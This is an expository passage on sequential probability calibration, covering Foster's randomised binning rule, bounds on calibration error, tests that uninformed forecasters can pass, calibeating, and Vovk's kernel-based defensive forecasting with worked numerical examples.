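Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave a rule that one could follow with pencil and paper. He says it is almost identical to the first algorithm he and Vohra found in 1991, which had a very long proof.

The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal bins and only ever announces the midpoint of a bin. Suppose he has announced the midpoint of bin $i$ on $n_i$ days so far, and $r_i$ of them were wet. The bin is in balance if the frequency $r_i/n_i$ lies inside it, and a bin he has never used also counts as balanced. Otherwise the bin has either an excess of wet days over what its upper edge allows or a deficit below what its lower edge requires:

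$$E_i = r_i - n_i\,\frac{i}{m}, \qquad D_i = n_i\,\frac{i-1}{m} - r_i .$$

In each round he does the following.

1. If some bin is in balance, he announces its midpoint.
2. If no bin is in balance, he finds two neighbouring bins, the lower with an excess $E$ and the upper with a deficit $D$. He announces the upper midpoint with probability $E/(D+E)$ and the lower midpoint with probability $D/(D+E)$.

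Such a pair exists whenever no bin is in balance. The lowest bin can't have a deficit, because no frequency is below 0, and the highest can't have an excess, because no frequency is above 1. So the lowest has an excess and the highest a deficit. The first bin with a deficit, counting from the bottom, is therefore just above one with an excess.

Foster's paper misprints the second step, giving a pair of bins one place too high. The rule above follows the correction in Carvajal's *Statistical calibration* (2009).

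Suppose that the forecaster uses five bins and that after 50 rounds the record looks like this.

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with this forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wet days that would be in balance | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 |
| Actual wet days | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Imbalance | excess 1 | excess 2 | deficit 1 | deficit 1 | deficit 1 |

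No bin is in balance, so the forecaster uses the two neighbouring bins where excess turns into deficit. The bin at 0.3 has an excess of $E = 2$ and the bin at 0.5 has a deficit of $D = 1$. He announces 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 0.3 with probability 1/3. Because the two bins meet at 0.4, a wet day shifts the count in the chosen bin by 0.6 and a dry day shifts it by 0.4 in the opposite direction.

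| Draw | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (probability 1/3) | excess grows from 2 to 2.6 | excess shrinks from 2 to 1.6 |
| 0.5 (probability 2/3) | deficit shrinks from 1 to 0.4 | deficit grows from 1 to 1.4 |

Dawid's adversary would make it rain after a forecast of 0.3 and keep it dry after 0.5, which would worsen the calibration error in either case. But it doesn't know which forecast the forecaster has drawn, so it has to pick one outcome for both. If it picks rain, it adds to the excess of rain in the 0.3 bin with probability 1/3, but reduces the deficit of rain in the 0.5 bin with probability 2/3.

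The probabilities are chosen so that harm and repair cancel. To see this, measure the imbalance by the sum of its squares, which for these two bins is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. After rain the expected sum is

$$\tfrac13\,(2.6^2 + 1^2) + \tfrac23\,(2^2 + 0.4^2) = 5.36,$$

and after a dry day it is 5.16. If the adversary could match the outcome to the draw, the expected sum would be 6.56.

The remaining increases, 0.36 and 0.16, are the squares of the shifts 0.6 and 0.4. The larger part of the change, which is proportional to the existing imbalance, has an expected value of zero for either outcome. This holds for every pair the rule can select, and a bin that was in balance has no existing imbalance to enlarge. In any round the expected sum of squares therefore rises by at most 1, and after $T$ rounds it is at most $T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the imbalances of the $m$ bins then add up to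 no more than $\sqrt{mT}$ on average. Even a balanced bin may have a frequency half a bin's width away from its midpoint, so the expected absolute calibration score is at most

$$\frac{1}{2m} + \sqrt{\frac{m}{T}} .$$

Foster proved his result by a more general route, using a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. It covers repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers and one player wants to steer the average payoff into a convex target region. The player can do so if, whenever the average is outside the region, he has a randomised move whose expected payoff lies on the region's side of a suitable dividing plane, whatever the opponent does. In the forecasting game, the list holds the excesses and deficits of all the bins, and the target is the region where none of them is positive. The two-bin draw is the move that satisfies Blackwell's condition.

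Carvajal's version of the result also makes the waiting time uniform. For every $\varepsilon$ there is a date, the same for all weather sequences, after which the probability that the imbalance per round ever reaches $\varepsilon$ is below $\varepsilon$.

### How fast the error can shrink

The bound on the total absolute error of Foster's rule is $T/(2m) + \sqrt{mT}$. Adding bins shrinks the first term but increases the second. Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* that the best compromise is to use about $T^{1/3}$ bins, which gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$. Hart's argument gives the same rate, since it reaches an average error of $1/N$ after $N^3$ rounds.

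For two decades nobody knew whether a forecaster could do better. The only lower bound came from fair coin flips, which cause an error of order $\sqrt T$ through luck alone. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) explains why this bound was hard to improve. Suppose the adversary divides the game into $k = T^{1/3}$ periods and makes it rain with probability $i/k$ throughout the $i$-th. A forecaster who always announces the real probability uses $k$ different values. Luck makes each of them wrong by about $\sqrt{T/k}$ days, so the total error is again of order $T^{2/3}$. But a forecaster can get a lower calibration error by announcing the overall average every day, because this puts all the days into one bin, where the total error is only of order $\sqrt T$.

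A forecaster can also use later forecasts to hide earlier calibration errors. Suppose he knows that a fair coin decides the weather for the first third of the days, that the second third is all wet, and that the last third is all dry. He forecasts 50% throughout the first third. If fewer than half of those days are wet, he keeps forecasting 50% into the wet third until half of all his 50% days have been wet. If more than half are wet, he does the same in the dry third. He finishes with no calibration error, although he forecast 50% on days when he knew the weather.

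Qiao and Valiant found two countermeasures for the adversary. The first, early stopping, punishes a forecaster whose total error is large at any point. Once the total reaches some level $B$, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end. At least half of $B$ must come from forecast values with too many wet days or from values with too many dry days. If it comes from those with too many wet days, the adversary makes it rain on every remaining day, and no forecast can then reduce the surplus. The second, sidestepping, makes it harder for the forecaster to cover up past errors. If the 50% days have been too wet, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that further forecasts of 50% tend to increase the surplus. Using both countermeasures, they proved that an adversary can force a total error of order $T^{0.528}$.

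Their proof reduces calibration to a board game. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of this game to help the forecaster as well. The board is a row of $n$ cells, which stand for neighbouring ranges of probability. In each round, the first player points at an empty cell, and the second writes a plus or a minus in it. Before writing, the second player may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

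A plus sign marks a forecast value that has had too many wet days. If there is a surplus at 70% and the chance of rain is now 50%, announcing 70% again will tend to reduce the surplus, so the second player may erase plus signs to the right of the current cell. A minus sign marks a value with too many dry days, and by the same reasoning the second player may erase minus signs to the left. The remaining signs represent errors that the forecaster never got to correct. If the first player could preserve a fixed share of $n$ signs through $n$ rounds, no forecaster could guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

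Dagan and colleagues showed that the second player can limit the number of surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The second player treats the two halves of the board as separate games and divides each half the same way. If the first player keeps going back and forth between the halves, many signs get erased. If it stays in the left half for a long time and then moves to the right, its first move there erases every minus sign on the left. The second player can then safely favour minus signs on the right, which leaves fewer plus signs. The bound gives a forecaster with a total error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon/18}$. This was the first improvement on the 1998 rate, although the proof didn't give a value for $\varepsilon$.

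The same paper raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$ with an oblivious adversary, so an adversary can make the error grow faster than $\sqrt T$ without reacting to the forecaster.

Two papers from 2026 fill gaps in the upper bound. Dagan and colleagues had used Hart's minimax step, which proved that a good forecaster exists but gave no practical way to run one. Zhang runs their procedure on estimates of the adversary's probabilities and adds a Blackwell-style correction to control the estimation error. His forecaster takes computing time of order $T^{7/2}\log T$ for the whole game. Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy for the board game and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, though their proof uses the minimax step again.

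| Source | Result on the total absolute error |
|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra (1998) | a forecaster can keep it to order $T^{2/3}$ |
| Qiao and Valiant (2020) | an adversary can force $T^{0.528}$ |
| Dagan and colleagues (2024) | a forecaster can keep it to $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$ with $\varepsilon$ unspecified; an adversary can force $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Zhang (2026) | polynomial-time forecaster with the same upper bound, up to a logarithmic factor |
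| Dai and Fishelson (2026) | a forecaster can keep it to $T^{0.662942288}$ |

The true exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.66295. The recent gain is small in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the total error over a million rounds is 10,000 under the old bound, about 9,500 under the new one, and about 1,830 under the lower bound. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) also lists the best rate as unknown. It studies a harder task, in which the forecaster must be calibrated within many groups of rounds at once. The best known upper bound for that task is still $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

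Other error measures have other rates. For the total squared error $S$, *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) cites a bound of about $\sqrt T$. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) cites an improvement to about $T^{1/3}$, for a version of $S$ that averages over the forecaster's draws. By the earlier comparison of the two scores, the total absolute error is at most $\sqrt{TS}$. A squared error of $T^{1/3}$ therefore only guarantees an absolute error of $T^{2/3}$, which doesn't beat the results in the table.

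Ji and Gu proved that the best possible rate for smooth calibration is exactly of order $\sqrt T$. In classical calibration, an adversary can force an absolute error of $T^{0.54389}$ even when the forecaster randomises, so classical calibration is provably harder than smooth calibration.

### A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather

Foster's rule doesn't model the weather. Carvajal remarks that it draws no information about the future from the history and is only meant to compensate for its own past inaccuracies. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" and consider "forecasting" a misnomer. Someone who knows no meteorology can therefore pass the calibration test in any climate, so the test doesn't distinguish experts from impostors.

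Checking selected days as well as the overall record makes the test stricter, but no countable list of such checks repairs it. Suppose that two dry days and two wet days alternate forever, and someone always announces a 50% chance of rain. He is calibrated on all days taken together, and also on the odd and even days taken separately, but not on the days that follow two dry ones, because all of those are wet. As Foster and Vohra report, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can stay calibrated under any countable collection of rules for selecting days, whatever the weather. The rules that a computer can carry out are countable, so he can stay calibrated under all of them at once.

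Alvaro Sandroni then showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass other tests besides calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it with a chance of at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever those probabilities are, then some randomised forecaster without that knowledge also passes it with a chance of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence.

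The proof reuses Hart's argument. If Nature announced how it would choose its probabilities, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, and he would have to pass the test. The minimax theorem turns this into one strategy that works against all of Nature's choices. Keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester much either, since a forecaster who is unsure which of several good tests he faces can treat the mixture as a single good test. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests without a deadline, as long as a rejection depends only on the forecasts made up to the time of the rejection.

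Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the weather has true probabilities. In their game, a sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and buys or sells rain tickets at the forecast price, but he may never risk going into debt. He refutes the forecaster if his capital grows without limit. Every betting strategy is then a statistical test. These tests can check calibration, but also other properties such as the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running frequency of a random sequence should stray from its expected value.

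When forecasts are visible and Dawid's adversary chooses the outcomes, the sceptic can, with suitable stakes, double his capital every day by betting on rain after forecasts below 50% and against it after all others. Vovk and Shafer let the forecaster randomise and require the sceptic to say in advance how he will bet at each possible forecast. The forecaster can then, with probability one, keep the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich, whatever the outcomes. Since the sceptic can combine countably many betting strategies into one by dividing his starting capital among them, the forecaster can pass countably many tests together. Vovk and Shafer warn against overstating this result, because a strategy with a tiny share of the capital takes very long to show a profit.

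These theorems show that a good calibration record doesn't prove knowledge, but a bad record is still informative. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits whose ten-year forecasts he followed between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Both groups failed the calibration test, since neither was using anything like Foster's rule. The traveller with the umbrella is no worse off if the local forecaster is an impostor, as long as it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. But the traveller can't learn from the calibration score whether a better forecaster was available.

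### Adding a measure of informativeness

The usual reply to the criticism is to score forecasts on more than calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart compare two forecasters in a climate where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both are calibrated, but only the first is useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first forecaster and 1/4 for the second.

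The Brier score is the sum of two parts,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (x_t - p_t)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(x_t - \bar x_T(p_t)\bigr)^2}_{\text{refinement}} \;+\; K_T ,$$

where $\bar x_T(p)$ is again the frequency of rain on the days with forecast $p$. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather is among days that received the same forecast, so a low value is good. It depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days, and the numbers he attaches to the groups affect only $K_T$. The ten-day record from the beginning has a Brier score of 0.225, of which 0.025 is calibration error and 0.2 is refinement. Someone who announces 75% and 25% in the alternating climate has the opposite weakness. He sorts the days perfectly, with a refinement score of 0, but his labels are wrong and cost him 1/16.

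Foster and Hart see expertise as the ability to sort days into groups with similar outcomes. A forecaster who has noticed that rain tends to last exactly two days can separate the second day of a wet spell from the day after it. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the variance in each group is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. No randomised method can achieve this in every climate, because if a fair coin decides each day's weather, the refinement score (the average variance within groups) stays near 0.25 whatever the forecaster does.

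For the same reason, Sandroni's theorem also applies to a test that sets a pass mark for the Brier score. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always announces 50% and scores exactly 1/4, so a test that this forecaster is sure to pass can't require a better score. But someone who always announces 50% scores 1/4 whatever the weather, and so always passes. The Brier score is informative when used to compare forecasters on the same days.

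An expert could guarantee calibration by running Foster's rule, but he would have to ignore what he knows about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore ask whether one can remove a given forecaster's calibration error while keeping his sorting. With hindsight, one can do this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on all the days that received it, which lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration score. They call an improvement of at least this size calibeating, and they prove that one can achieve it day by day, up to an error that vanishes in the long run. They do this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days with the same forecast. In the alternating climate, applying this method to the forecasts of 75% and 25% gives 100% and 0% from the third day on.

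This procedure is deterministic and works for any weather and any original forecasts, even if the frequencies never converge. But by Oakes's theorem its own forecasts can't always be calibrated, so a third person might be able to calibeat them. Foster and Hart avoid this with a randomised procedure whose forecasts are calibrated and whose Brier score is, in the long run, no higher than the original forecaster's refinement score. It can also do this for several forecasters at once. The procedure still requires no knowledge of the weather, but it does require somebody else's forecasts, and the result is only as informative as those forecasts allow.

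The results so far use squared distances. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart examine whether they hold under every bounded proper scoring rule, a bounded penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by announcing the true probability. A forecaster who is calibrated under the squared penalty is calibrated under all of these rules, because the calibration error under any of them is at most a constant times the square root of the squared calibration error. The same isn't true of calibeating. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which calibeats the other under the squared penalty but not under the spherical rule, another standard penalty. Which of two calibrated forecasters is more informative can therefore depend on the scoring rule. To calibeat under all these rules at once, a forecaster has to group days more finely, putting two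 days together only if his own forecast was the same on both and so was the original one.

The choice of scoring rule matters because each decision problem defines its own. If a traveller always takes the best action for the announced probability, his loss is a proper scoring rule. The calibration score under this rule equals his regret, the average amount by which he could have reduced his loss by choosing, for each forecast value, the single best action for the days with that forecast. If forecasts are calibrated, every user's regret therefore vanishes in the long run, whatever the losses from umbrellas and wet clothes, provided those losses are bounded.

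## Deterministic forecasts that pass every continuous test

Foster's rule loses its guarantee if the adversary learns each randomly drawn forecast before choosing the outcome. The other way to avoid Oakes's impossibility result is to keep the forecasts deterministic and public but use only continuous tests, which don't jump when a forecast changes slightly. Dawid's adversary needs such a jump to make the forecaster fail. Three definitions of calibration use this idea, and they are more similar than their names suggest.

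### Weak, smooth and continuous calibration

Kakade and Foster introduced weak calibration in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2004). It uses test functions $w$ that take values between 0 and 1 and are Lipschitz, meaning that $|w(p)-w(q)|$ never exceeds some constant times $|p-q|$. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if $g_T(w)$ goes to zero for every such $w$ on every sequence of outcomes. The word "weak" comes from weak convergence of probability distributions.

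Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, prefer to smooth the calibration score itself. For each round, they average the outcomes and the forecasts over all rounds with a similar forecast, giving closer forecasts more weight. The gap between these two averages is the local error, and the smooth score is the mean size of the local errors. Suppose it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The classical score compares 30.01% with 5% and 29.99% with 80%, so the error is large. The smooth score pools the 300 days, 90 of which (30%) were wet, so the error is almost zero.

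Continuous calibration, the version with fractional bins, came last. Foster and Hart showed in 2021 that it implies the other two for every limit on the slope. For weak calibration, the proof compares similar tests. If two tests never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their averages $g_T$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because no forecast error exceeds 1. For a given slope limit, there are finitely many tests such that every other test lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. A forecaster who passes these tests therefore nearly passes all the others, and at a common rate.

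The converse is almost true. Any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 lies within $\varepsilon$ of a piecewise linear function, which is Lipschitz. A forecaster who passes every Lipschitz test, uniformly over all sequences, therefore passes every continuous test too. In practice, the earlier constructions tuned the forecaster to a chosen slope limit and tolerance and restarted him with stricter settings from time to time, whereas continuous calibration requires one forecaster who meets all the settings. The slope-limited tests that Ji and Gu call smooth are closer to what Kakade and Foster called weak.

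### Setting a price that leaves nothing to win

To prove that such a forecaster exists, Vovk and colleagues return to the sceptic who bets on rain at the forecast price. In each round, the sceptic first announces the number of tickets $S(p)$ he would buy at each possible price $p$, where a negative number means that he sells. Suppose that $S$ is continuous. The forecaster then sets the price as follows.

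1. If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, he announces that $p$.
2. If $S$ is positive throughout, he announces 1.
3. If $S$ is negative throughout, he announces 0.

In the first case the sceptic doesn't bet. In the second he buys tickets that cost 1 and pay at most 1, and in the third he gives away tickets on which he may have to pay out. So his profit, $S(p)(x-p)$, is never positive, whatever the outcome $x$ and even if the adversary has seen $p$. There are no other cases, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The sceptic who buys below 50% and sells at 50% or above isn't covered, because his $S$ jumps from positive to negative at 50% without ever being zero.

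Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a version that starts by checking $S$ at 0 and 1. If $S(1) \ge 0$, the forecaster can safely announce 1, even if $S$ has a zero elsewhere. If $S(0) \le 0$, he can safely announce 0. Otherwise $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and he finds a zero by repeatedly halving the interval.

Vovk's note *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the idea to Leonid Levin, who published the essentials in 1976. Kakade and Foster rediscovered it, as did Akimichi Takemura with several co-authors.

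### Many tests in a single bet

The forecaster has no real sceptic to face, so he invents one whose bet covers all the tests he wants to pass. Let the tests be $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_d$. Before round $T$, the accumulated error on test $j$ is

$$E_j = \sum_{s<T} \varphi_j(p_s)\,(x_s - p_s).$$

If $E_j$ is positive, it has rained too often after forecasts to which $\varphi_j$ gives a high weight. A bettor who expects this to continue would buy tickets in proportion to $E_j\,\varphi_j(p)$. Adding up these bets over all the tests gives

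$$S_T(p) = \sum_{j} E_j\,\varphi_j(p) = \sum_{s<T} k(p_s, p)\,(x_s - p_s), \qquad k(p,q) = \sum_j \varphi_j(p)\,\varphi_j(q).$$

The kernel $k$ determines how much an error made at forecast $p_s$ counts when the forecaster considers announcing $p$. Vovk and colleagues reached the same formula by dividing a sceptic's money among many accounts. Each account stakes a fraction of its capital on an error of one sign near one forecast value, and the combined bet becomes proportional to $S_T$ as that fraction shrinks to zero. They named the resulting forecaster K29, and Vovk's slides connect it to a law of large numbers that Kolmogorov published in 1929.

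To see why the method works, let $Q_T$ be the sum of the squares of all the accumulated errors after round $T$. Expanding the squares gives

$$Q_T = Q_{T-1} + 2\,S_T(p_T)\,(x_T - p_T) + (x_T - p_T)^2\,k(p_T,p_T).$$

The middle term is twice the invented sceptic's profit, which is never positive. The last term is at most $c^2$, the largest value of $k(p,p)$. Therefore $Q_T \le c^2 T$. Foster's randomised rule controls a similar sum of squares, but its middle term is zero only on average over the random draws.

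The bound also covers every weighted combination of the tests. If $w = v_1\varphi_1 + \dots + v_d\varphi_d$ and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the square root of $v_1^2 + \dots + v_d^2$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t\le T} w(p_t)(x_t - p_t)\Bigr| \le c\,\lVert v\rVert\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |g_T(w)| \le \frac{c\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt T}.$$

This holds on every sequence and after every number of rounds, and no probability enters into it.

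An approximate zero is enough for the forecaster. If he stops the search when $|S_T(p)|$ is at most 1/2, the middle term adds at most 1 to $Q_T$ in that round, and the total still grows linearly. With $d$ tests he stores only the $d$ accumulated errors, so the work per round doesn't grow with the length of the history.

### Ten rounds against Dawid's adversary

The kernel $k(p,q) = 1 + pq$ comes from two tests, $\varphi_1(p) = 1$ and $\varphi_2(p) = p$. The invented bet is the straight line $S(p) = E_1 + E_2\,p$. The first forecast is arbitrary because there are no errors yet, so we use 1/2. Dawid's adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

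| Round | Bet $S(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | $E_1$ afterwards | $E_2$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.50 − 0.25p | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 − 0.25p | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 4 | −0.50 − 1.25p | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 − 1.25p | 0.4 | 1 | 1.10 | −1.01 |
| 6 | 1.10 − 1.01p | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −2.01 |
| 7 | 0.10 − 2.01p | 0.050 | 1 | 1.05 | −1.96 |
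| 8 | 1.05 − 1.96p | 0.535 | 0 | 0.52 | −2.25 |
| 9 | 0.52 − 2.25p | 0.229 | 1 | 1.29 | −2.07 |
| 10 | 1.29 − 2.07p | 0.621 | 0 | 0.67 | −2.46 |

In rounds 2, 3, 4 and 6 the line has no zero between 0 and 1, so the forecaster announces either 0 or 1. From round 7 on he announces the line's zero, which falls alternately below and above 1/2. The next two zeros are 0.271 and 0.617.

The test $w(p) = \tfrac12 - p$ shows how quickly the forecasts must approach 1/2. It combines the two basic tests with coefficients $1/2$ and $-1$, so $\lVert v\rVert = \sqrt{5/4}$. Since $k(p,p) = 1 + p^2$ is at most 2, the total weighted error on this test is at most $\sqrt{5/4}\,\sqrt{2T} = \sqrt{5T/2}$.

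Every round against Dawid's adversary pushes this total up. After a forecast below 1/2 it rains, so both the weight $\tfrac12 - p$ and the error $1-p$ are positive. After a forecast of 1/2 or more it stays dry, and neither the weight nor the error is positive. The error is always at least 1/2 in size, so each round adds at least half the distance between the forecast and 1/2. Comparing this with the upper bound gives

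$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|p_t - \tfrac12\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{10}{T}} .$$

For the ten rounds in the table, the bound on the average distance is 1, which is useless, while the actual average is about 0.30. The bound falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and to 0.01 after 100,000.

In this game, passing two tests is enough to pass every continuous test. Nearly all the forecasts end up near 1/2, where any continuous weight is almost constant. The test $\varphi_1$ ensures that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero, so the weighted average does too. The forecaster still fails the classical two-bin test, as every deterministic forecaster does against this adversary.

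Foster and Hart describe an even simpler defence against this adversary, which is to announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, so that dry and wet days alternate. That defence depends on knowing the adversary, whereas the kernel forecaster uses only the record.

### A kernel for all continuous tests

The kernel $1 + pq$ is too coarse for some other weather sequences. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is 20%, 40% when it is 50%, and 90% when it is 80%, and that the middle forecast is twice as common as each of the others. The errors then cancel in both basic tests, although every forecast is off by ten percentage points. A tent function with its peak at 0.5 would detect these errors.

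To cover all such functions at once, Vovk suggested the kernel

$$k(p,q) = \tfrac12\min(p,q)^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,\,1-q)^2 + \tfrac56 .$$

It corresponds to an infinite list of tests, but the forecaster never has to write them down, since $S_T$ contains only values of $k$. The price is that he must now sum over all past rounds. In the bound, $\lVert v\rVert$ gives way to a measure of how steep the test function is,

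$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \Bigl(\int_0^1 w(p)\,dp\Bigr)^2 + \int_0^1 w'(p)^2\,dp ,$$

and $c^2$ is $4/3$, the value of $k(p,p)$ at either end. Any function made of finitely many straight pieces without jumps has a finite norm, and such functions come as close as we like to any continuous function. The kernel forecaster therefore passes every continuous test, at a rate that doesn't depend on the outcomes. This is continuous calibration, achieved by one deterministic rule.

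A steeper test has a larger norm, so the bound takes more rounds to become small. A tent with height 1 that reaches zero at a distance of 0.1 on either side of its peak has a squared norm of 20.01. The bound on $|g_T(w)|$ is then about $5.2/\sqrt T$, which falls to 0.01 only after some 267,000 rounds. A bin with vertical edges has an infinite norm, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

The average $g_T$ is also taken over all rounds, including those with forecasts far from the peak, which is why Vovk claims good calibration near a given value only if the total weight of the forecasts there is much larger than $\sqrt T$. Over a million days, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so a forecast value used on only 1,000 of them could still be badly wrong.

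Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* describes a variant called K29\*, which improves the constant. The forecaster looks for a $p$ with $S_T(p) = (p - \tfrac12)\,k(p,p)$ instead of a zero of $S_T(p)$. The sum of squares $Q_T$ then grows by $p(1-p)\,k(p,p)$ whether it rains or not. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of an outcome whose true probability is $p$, so even against an adversary, the accumulated error is no larger than a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would typically have by chance. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, this halves the bound for every test.

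Vovk and colleagues also tried the original method, using a bell-shaped kernel that counts only past forecasts within a few hundredths of $p$. On 1,000 simulated coin flips, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. The researchers then appended 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The kernel method's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but stayed around 50% for a while on the way up.

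The kernel can compare the circumstances of two rounds, such as the recent weather, as well as their forecasts. Tests must be continuous in the forecast but need not be continuous in the circumstances. In the earlier climate with alternating pairs of dry and wet days, for example, the forecaster can add a test for the days after two dry ones, which are all wet. The total error on those days is the sum of the terms $1 - p_t$, which he can keep to order $\sqrt T$ only if his forecasts on them approach 100% on average. Vovk calls this property resolution. A forecaster whose tests include the right circumstances can therefore become informative as well as calibrated, but somebody has to choose those circumstances.

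### Accounting for past mistakes

Perdomo and Recht defend this kind of backcasting as accounting, which needs no assumption that the future resembles the past. Anyone can calculate a basketball player's free-throw success rate so far, whether or not it helps predict the next shot.

They also show what such accounting is worth to people who use the forecasts. Let $f(p,x)$ be some quantity that depends on the forecast and the outcome, for example the loss of a traveller who chooses his clothes according to the forecast. If the outcome really had probability $p$, the expected value of $f$ would be $p f(p,1) + (1-p) f(p,0)$. The difference between the actual and the expected value is

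$$(x-p)\,\bigl(f(p,1) - f(p,0)\bigr),$$

which is a forecast error with a weight. If this weight is one of the kernel's tests, the traveller's average loss differs from what the forecasts led him to expect by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. In hindsight, the weather looks as if someone had drawn it with the announced probabilities, at least to those who check only quantities of this kind. The traveller's weight must be continuous, however, and it isn't if his clothes change abruptly at 70% while the choice affects him differently on wet and dry days.

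In his slides, Vovk points out a limit that no choice of kernel removes. Suppose a decision maker picks 0 or 1 in each round and the outcome always equals the choice. Picking 0 gives a loss of 1 if the outcome is 0 and 2 if it is 1, while picking 1 gives a loss of 2 if the outcome is 0 and none if it is 1. A decision maker who is certain that the outcome will be 0 picks 0, is right, and has a loss of 1. This repeats forever, although picking 1 would have given no loss. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they describe only what happens after the choices he makes. He would have to experiment with the other choice to learn what happens after it.

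### Finding fixed points without looking for them

Continuous calibration is more useful when outcomes respond to the forecast itself. In the earlier commuter example, the chance of a traffic jam is $0.9 - 0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$, so only a forecast of 56.25% equals the resulting chance. The forecaster there needed this formula to find the right number. The kernel forecaster finds it without the formula, or even the information that commuters respond to the forecast.

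With the kernel $1 + pq$, the function $w(p) = (0.9 - 0.6p) - p = 0.9 - 1.6p$ is one of the tests, so its total weighted error is at most $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 1.6^2}\,\sqrt{2T}$, or about $2.6\sqrt T$. In each round, the expected value of the error $x_t - p_t$ is $w(p_t)$, so the round's expected contribution to the total is $w(p_t)^2 = 2.56\,(p_t - 0.5625)^2$. The expected average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5625 is therefore at most about $1.01/\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds, the typical distance is at most about 0.1.

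The argument works for any continuous reaction $f$, with $f(p) - p$ as the test, so nearly all forecasts must end up close to fixed points of $f$. Foster and Hart concluded in 2018 that a forecaster who remains smoothly calibrated when his forecasts leak must be able to find approximate fixed points of any continuous function. Finding them is easy with two outcomes but becomes the main difficulty with more.

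### More than two outcomes

Suppose the weather can be rain, snow or dry. A forecast is now three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible forecasts form a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one outcome. The invented bet has one component for each outcome, so $S(p)$ is a vector. The forecaster needs a point $p$ with $S(p)\cdot(x-p) \le 0$ for each of the three corners $x$, where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results.

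Halving an interval no longer works, because it relies on the fact that a continuous real-valued function that is positive at one end and negative at the other must be zero somewhere in between. $S(p)$ is now a vector, which can turn continuously to the opposite direction without ever being zero. Foster and Hart instead use Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map of the triangle into itself has a fixed point. Their map moves each $p$ by $S(p)$ and, if the result lies outside the triangle, replaces it with the nearest point in the triangle.

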